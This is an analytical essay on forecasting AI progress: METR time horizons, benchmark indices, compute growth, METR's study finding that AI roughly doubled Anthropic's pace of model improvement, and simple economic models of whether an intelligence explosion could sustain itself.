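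Horizons grew roughly exponentially both before and after 2024, but the rate rose from about 3.4 times a year to between 7 and 17 times, depending on the tasks and the starting date. Horizons kept doubling, as the earlier trend suggested, but forecasts that relied on the earlier doubling time were much too low. In Farmer and Lafond's cost records, longer histories gave better forecasts. For horizons, the short recent history did better, although in early 2025 there were good statistical reasons to distrust it.

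### Running out of hard tasks

During much of 2026, METR could barely measure the best models. To fit its curve, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and by the spring the best models failed few of the tasks. According to the tracker, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks.

METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration early in the year could have been a statistical artefact.

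The lengths of the hardest tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off to do it. The November tasks raise the limit on the task lengths METR can test, but METR again relies on estimates of how long they would take people.

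### A straight line and an exponential for the same progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The best score has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024, by about 15 points a year. Epoch estimates that it rose about half as fast before then.

ECI scores appear to grow linearly, by 15 points a year, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. Ramez Naam connects the two in *The Real World vs the Graphs* with a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon goes with about five more ECI points. By this rule, a gain of 15 points a year corresponds to three doublings, so horizons double every four months and grow eightfold a year. If the best model today scores *S* points and has a one-hour horizon, the best model in a year will score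 *S* + 15 and have an eight-hour horizon, and the best model in two years will score *S* + 30 and have a 64-hour horizon.

The two scales fit together because the chance of success in METR's formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, or equivalently on the difference between their logarithms. If we call 5 × log₂(*h*) the model's score and 5 × log₂(*t*) the task's difficulty, the chance depends on score minus difficulty, just as the expected result of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' ratings.

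The rule predicted Astra's horizon well. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes. Thirteen months of progress at 15 points a year adds about 16 points, which would bring the horizon to about 34 hours, close to the reported work week. But both measures rely largely on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

Neither scale can show whether AI itself is improving exponentially. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike a temperature scale, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size.

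A time horizon is given in hours, but it measures how difficult a task is, not how much work it involves. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that long software projects also tend to break down into shorter pieces. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split, but a team can divide a year-long project into many tasks of a few weeks each. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length. Its horizon would then rise sharply even if its ability was improving no faster than before.

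### Too slow and too fast

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, she called this much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She now expected the horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If horizons double every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, they will reach about 85 hours by then, which would make her first forecast more than three times too low and her correction slightly too high.

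A trend can also fail within months. One group of researchers measured time horizons for tasks that models answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is already about 30 minutes, more than three years earlier than predicted. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks used, so this estimate also comes from tests that are becoming too easy.

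Other forecasts were too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, by late 2026 AI completes software tasks that take people months. Two months are about 330 working hours, eight times Astra's reported horizon, so at the current pace AI is about eleven months behind the scenario. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since changed his mind more than once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him saying in November that the "intelligence explosion" will apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

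Surveys of experts have mostly moved towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two surveys taken a year apart. The median date for machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions are similar, but their answers in the later survey are 69 years apart, which suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

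These revisions are not evidence that the new dates are right. Sarma and colleagues stress that very few forecasts about general AI have reached their predicted dates, so nobody can say how well calibrated the forecasters are. The forecasts that can be checked are about benchmarks, and most of the benchmark forecasts discussed here were too low.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that the benchmark trends are "badly misleading" about AI's usefulness at actual work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. From these figures, he calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

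OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports success rates for tasks of two lengths. Fitting METR's curve to these rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives rough time horizons for OpenAI's own work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
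| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. At the rate the 80 per cent horizon grew, it would take about a year and a half to double. Naam reports the same slow growth at 80 per cent, and he is right that it falls far short of the forecasts. But the 50 per cent horizon, taken alone, shows the usual exponential growth. The 80 per cent figures are less certain, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

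Much of the difference in level arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's real programming problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who already knows the project about 2 to 8 hours. OpenAI's data imply 2.2 hours, which is at the bottom of that range.

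A constant gap would matter little in the long run. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months, or eight years at the slow pace of the 80 per cent horizon. The dispute is therefore mainly about how fast AI is improving at real work, and seven months of data from one company is too little to settle it.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. He compares the forecasts to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. On the first point, METR replies that horizons at 50 and 80 per cent have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. It can't check this at 99 per cent, because that would take many more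 very short tasks. In OpenAI's figures the two horizons did not grow together, which gives Marcus some support.

Nathan Witkin also argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The objection to the sample is less damaging to the trend than to the individual horizons. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The objection to the tasks is more serious, because models might improve faster on tidy tasks than on untidy ones.

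METR has tested this several times. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved on them at a similar rate. But all these tasks were scored automatically, which real work rarely is. In March 2026, METR asked open-source software maintainers to review code by AI agents that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to METR's *Notes*.

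In July, METR compared the cost of getting the same improvement from people and from AI models in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Of the six models METR tested, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The best model was cheaper than people for budgets up to about $3,300, above which people were cheaper.

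For its November update, which relied least on automatic scoring, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer, but this is much harder for questions such as which research project to start.

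OpenAI's data are similarly uneven. Its agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over these differences, and the tasks with the lowest success rates could become the bottleneck.

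### The computing behind the trend

These trends depend on rapidly growing inputs. Companies have increased the computing they use to train leading models about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips improve by about 49 per cent a year in performance per dollar. The rest of the growth has to come mostly from spending, which must rise about 3.4-fold a year unless companies run their chips for longer or use them more efficiently. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost of a training run more than 400 times.

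Nobody knows exactly how much the growth in horizons would slow if growth in computing slowed. The table gives two simple cases, both starting from today's doubling time of about four months. In the first, horizons grow strictly in step with computing, because finding better methods also takes large experiments. In the second, half of the growth in horizons comes from better methods that would arrive even if computing grew more slowly.

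| Growth in training computing | Doubling time if all growth depends on computing | Doubling time if half does |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2-fold a year | 9 months | 6 months |
| None | No growth | 8 months |

Kwa and colleagues expect slower growth in computing to slow the trend, with better algorithms making up part of the loss. Sarma and colleagues consider computing one of the more reliable guides to the near future, because it follows from the economics of hardware and investments companies have already made. It is therefore useful for forecasting a year or two ahead, but less so beyond the period those investments cover.

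The faster growth since 2024 may also have a temporary cause. Companies began to use much more computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of a company's computing, the company can increase that amount 50-fold by moving half its machines to it, but only once. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth would fall back from about tenfold a year. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

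Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, in its own study of the company, rules out faster growth in computing power used for training as the cause and attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

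## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI research is the most direct current test of the law of accelerating returns, because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Better chips also helped chip designers, but no chip could take over a designer's job. At Anthropic, AI models write code for later models while engineers direct and review the work. METR tried to measure how much difference this makes in its study of the company, published on 5 November 2026.

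### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing, efficiency, staff and code, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. According to METR, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic withheld information in only a few cases, when it considered the material too sensitive.

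The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the new pace is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

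METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the data.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic keeps increasing the computing it uses for training, but it was already doing so before October 2025. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI is responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's rate of progress, and without it the company would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Imas and Garicano, who emphasise spending, could also be partly right,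 since a company can spend more on staff, experiments and AI agents without its training runs growing any faster.

The public can check very little of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

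Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the evidence for AI's role that METR could publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Researchers said that AI had sped up their work a great deal, and one said that people can find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which work. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But other things changed at Anthropic in late 2025, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part at first.

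### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

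| Estimate | What it covers | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Models up to mid-July | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic's own estimate | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
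| METR, November | Including the newest internal models | 1.9 |
| METR, other choices of method | The same question | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | Wider comparison | 1.4 |

The figures differ partly because of their dates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because METR included new models like these.

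The rest is within the margin of error. A range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether progress has doubled or risen by slightly less, so METR and Anthropic could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed while using nearly the same data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects of its next models.

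Anthropic also published a measure of how much of its research Claude does. The share rose from close to zero early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. This share doesn't measure how fast the models improve. If that quarter took no time and the rest continued at its old pace, research would be only a third faster. Most of a doubling would have to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

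Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. Extrapolating a share is riskier than extrapolating a cost, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its growth must eventually slow. The tasks that researchers hand over last are also likely to be the hardest to automate.

### Other explanations for the faster trend

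Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, introduced in 2026, scored much higher than their predecessors. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives several possible explanations: a single result may mean little, Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have made an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company that makes such a jump gets some future progress early, but can't make another one every few months.

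The philosopher Toby Ord applies this to METR's data. Rodriguez reports that Ord calculates the pace has risen only about 1.4-fold, after allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos. The trend would then account for about 21 of the year's 29 points and the jump for about 8. dprkay's version, a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits well. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. A jump followed by the old pace is defensible if only public models are counted, but thezvi argues that the newer internal models rule it out.

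Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for its conclusion and left only the benchmark scores public. That may well be true, but readers then have to trust METR on the disputed point. The published scores are good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence that it sped up twofold.

Comparing companies raises a more serious challenge. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company sped up once. If reasoning models had doubled the pace of the whole field and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the leading scores would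 now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

This also weakens Rodriguez's argument for AI's role, which is that a breakthrough or a hiring spree might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, and it began when AI agents were still too weak to explain it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models.

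Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this view, though METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but checking the comparison with public data convinced him. OpenAI's unreleased models would be a better test. If AI assistance is now the main cause of the acceleration, OpenAI's internal progress should have sped up a second time, because its researchers have similar tools.

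Naam raises a different doubt by emphasising that 80 per cent time horizons have grown slowly in OpenAI's own research. METR accepts that the AECI measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. But Naam's figures measure how well agents work alone, while METR's interviews are about people working faster with AI's help. A researcher can save days with an agent that fails half the time if its failures are easy to spot. Benchmarks can also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that mathematics scores are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

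### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The company is progressing only twice as fast, which may seem odd if its employees work 12 times as fast.

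One possible explanation is the bottleneck arithmetic for slow fields. Suppose a piece of research takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 55 of them twelvefold but leaves the rest unchanged. Those 55 hours shrink to 4.6, so the total falls to just under 50 and the work goes about twice as fast. The 55 per cent was chosen to give this result, because nobody has published the real share.

On the same assumption, a sixfold gain on those 55 hours would have made the work as a whole 1.8 times as fast. Doubling that gain to twelvefold would add only 9 per cent to overall speed, and even infinitely fast AI could make the work only 2.2 times as fast. Any speedup beyond that would have to come from shortening the other 45 hours, which might include choosing what to study and waiting for experiments to finish.

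The estimates may also be too high. They came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and earlier research on how badly people judge such gains. AI also makes some tasks so easy that people do many more of them. A researcher who tries ten ideas instead of two may produce five times as much, but the extra eight were probably less promising.

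Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such claims more strictly. A fourfold gain would mean that the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including coding, meetings and thinking. The post says the models available when it was published were very unlikely to produce a gain this large.

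Counts of code have the same weakness as the polls. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every economic model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his modelling.

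### When the loop would sustain itself

If AI doubles the speed of research once, progress continues along a steeper straight line on a logarithmic chart. An intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps getting faster because each improved AI speeds up the next improvement, requires much more. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress even if the amount of computing stays fixed, and divides the loop into three links:

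better AI → more research labour → more research effort → better AI

The economists' equation for ideas gives the condition. Let *A* be how much research work AI software can do on a fixed stock of computers, and let *S* be research effort, so that d*A*/d*t* = θ*S*^λ*A*^φ, where φ is the feedback exponent. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that each 1 per cent improvement in *A* raises effort by *m* per cent. Effort is then proportional to *A*^*m*, and the equation becomes

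d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^(*m*λ + φ)

where *k* is a constant. Percentage growth speeds up only if *m*λ + φ is greater than 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as

*m* × λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research, the number of times the software eventually doubles for each doubling of effort. The table assumes a return of 1 (λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.4) and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

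| Effort gained per 1 per cent improvement in AI | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| 1 per cent | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 per cent | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |

AI improves itself in every row, but progress accelerates only in the last row. In the first row, an outside observer might still see rapid growth for years, particularly if companies were also adding computers.

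Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the link from better AI to more research labour, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful work. He also raises his estimate of how much research effort improves AI, but by less. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, so research brought higher returns than he had expected. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of these returns by more, since something else must explain the faster progress.

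That inference is sound for the past year but may not hold for the next year. A new method can raise the returns to research only until researchers have used up its easy gains. Returns are also hard to estimate from past data, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found when they surveyed the methods.

The benchmark scores don't yet show whether the rise is a one-off or part of a loop that feeds itself. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 29 points in the year after October 2025. At a constant pace, they would have gained 14.5 by the middle of the year. If the pace had doubled during the year, they would have gained about 12 by then, or 2.5 points less. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that two of Anthropic's internal models differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, so versions of a single model can differ by more than half of that 2.5-point gap. Rodriguez reports that METR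 thinks the acceleration may itself be increasing, but the published scores can't confirm this.

### Whether scarce computing blocks the loop

Researchers test ideas for improving AI by training models, which takes computing power. AI can add research labour much faster than companies can build data centres. If experiments limit the pace of research, a million AI systems working as researchers may spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

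How much this matters depends on whether more labour can make up for scarce computing, for example by designing better experiments or running them on a smaller scale. Economists often describe this with a formula in which research effort depends on labour *L* and computing *C*:

*S* = [½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The more negative ρ is, the less one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, effort approaches √(*L* × *C*). The equal weights are an assumption. Here is how much effort rises when labour grows but computing stays at 1.

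| | Labour × 2 | Labour × 4 | Labour × 12 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong bottleneck (ρ = −1) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moderate bottleneck (ρ = −0.5) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4 |
| No bottleneck (ρ = 0) | 1.4 | 2 | 3.5 | 10 | None |

Davidson argues that the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which hold that faster growth in labour achieves almost nothing unless computing also grows faster. Growth in labour sped up, growth in computing did not, and progress roughly doubled. He adds that the evidence does not rule out a later bottleneck, the kind he always considered most plausible.

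His argument depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, which nostalgebraist disputes. It also depends on how much labour AI has added, because the more labour it took to double the speed of progress, the tighter the bottleneck. If Anthropic's staff are right about a twelvefold gain, the doubling falls between the strong and moderate bottlenecks in the table, and further labour could at most double the speed again. If the true gain is fourfold, the same doubling suggests no bottleneck.

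Some discoveries may also depend on scale. If certain training methods help only very large models, researchers can't find or use them without ever larger training runs, however capable their AI assistants are. Davidson considers this possible, though he counts METR's findings on bottlenecks as evidence against it. METR saw no sign that limits on computing, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits.

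Researchers who accept METR's findings still disagree about what comes next. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said the report made him think superintelligence within one or two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Davidson changed his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately and thinks it "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times as fast.
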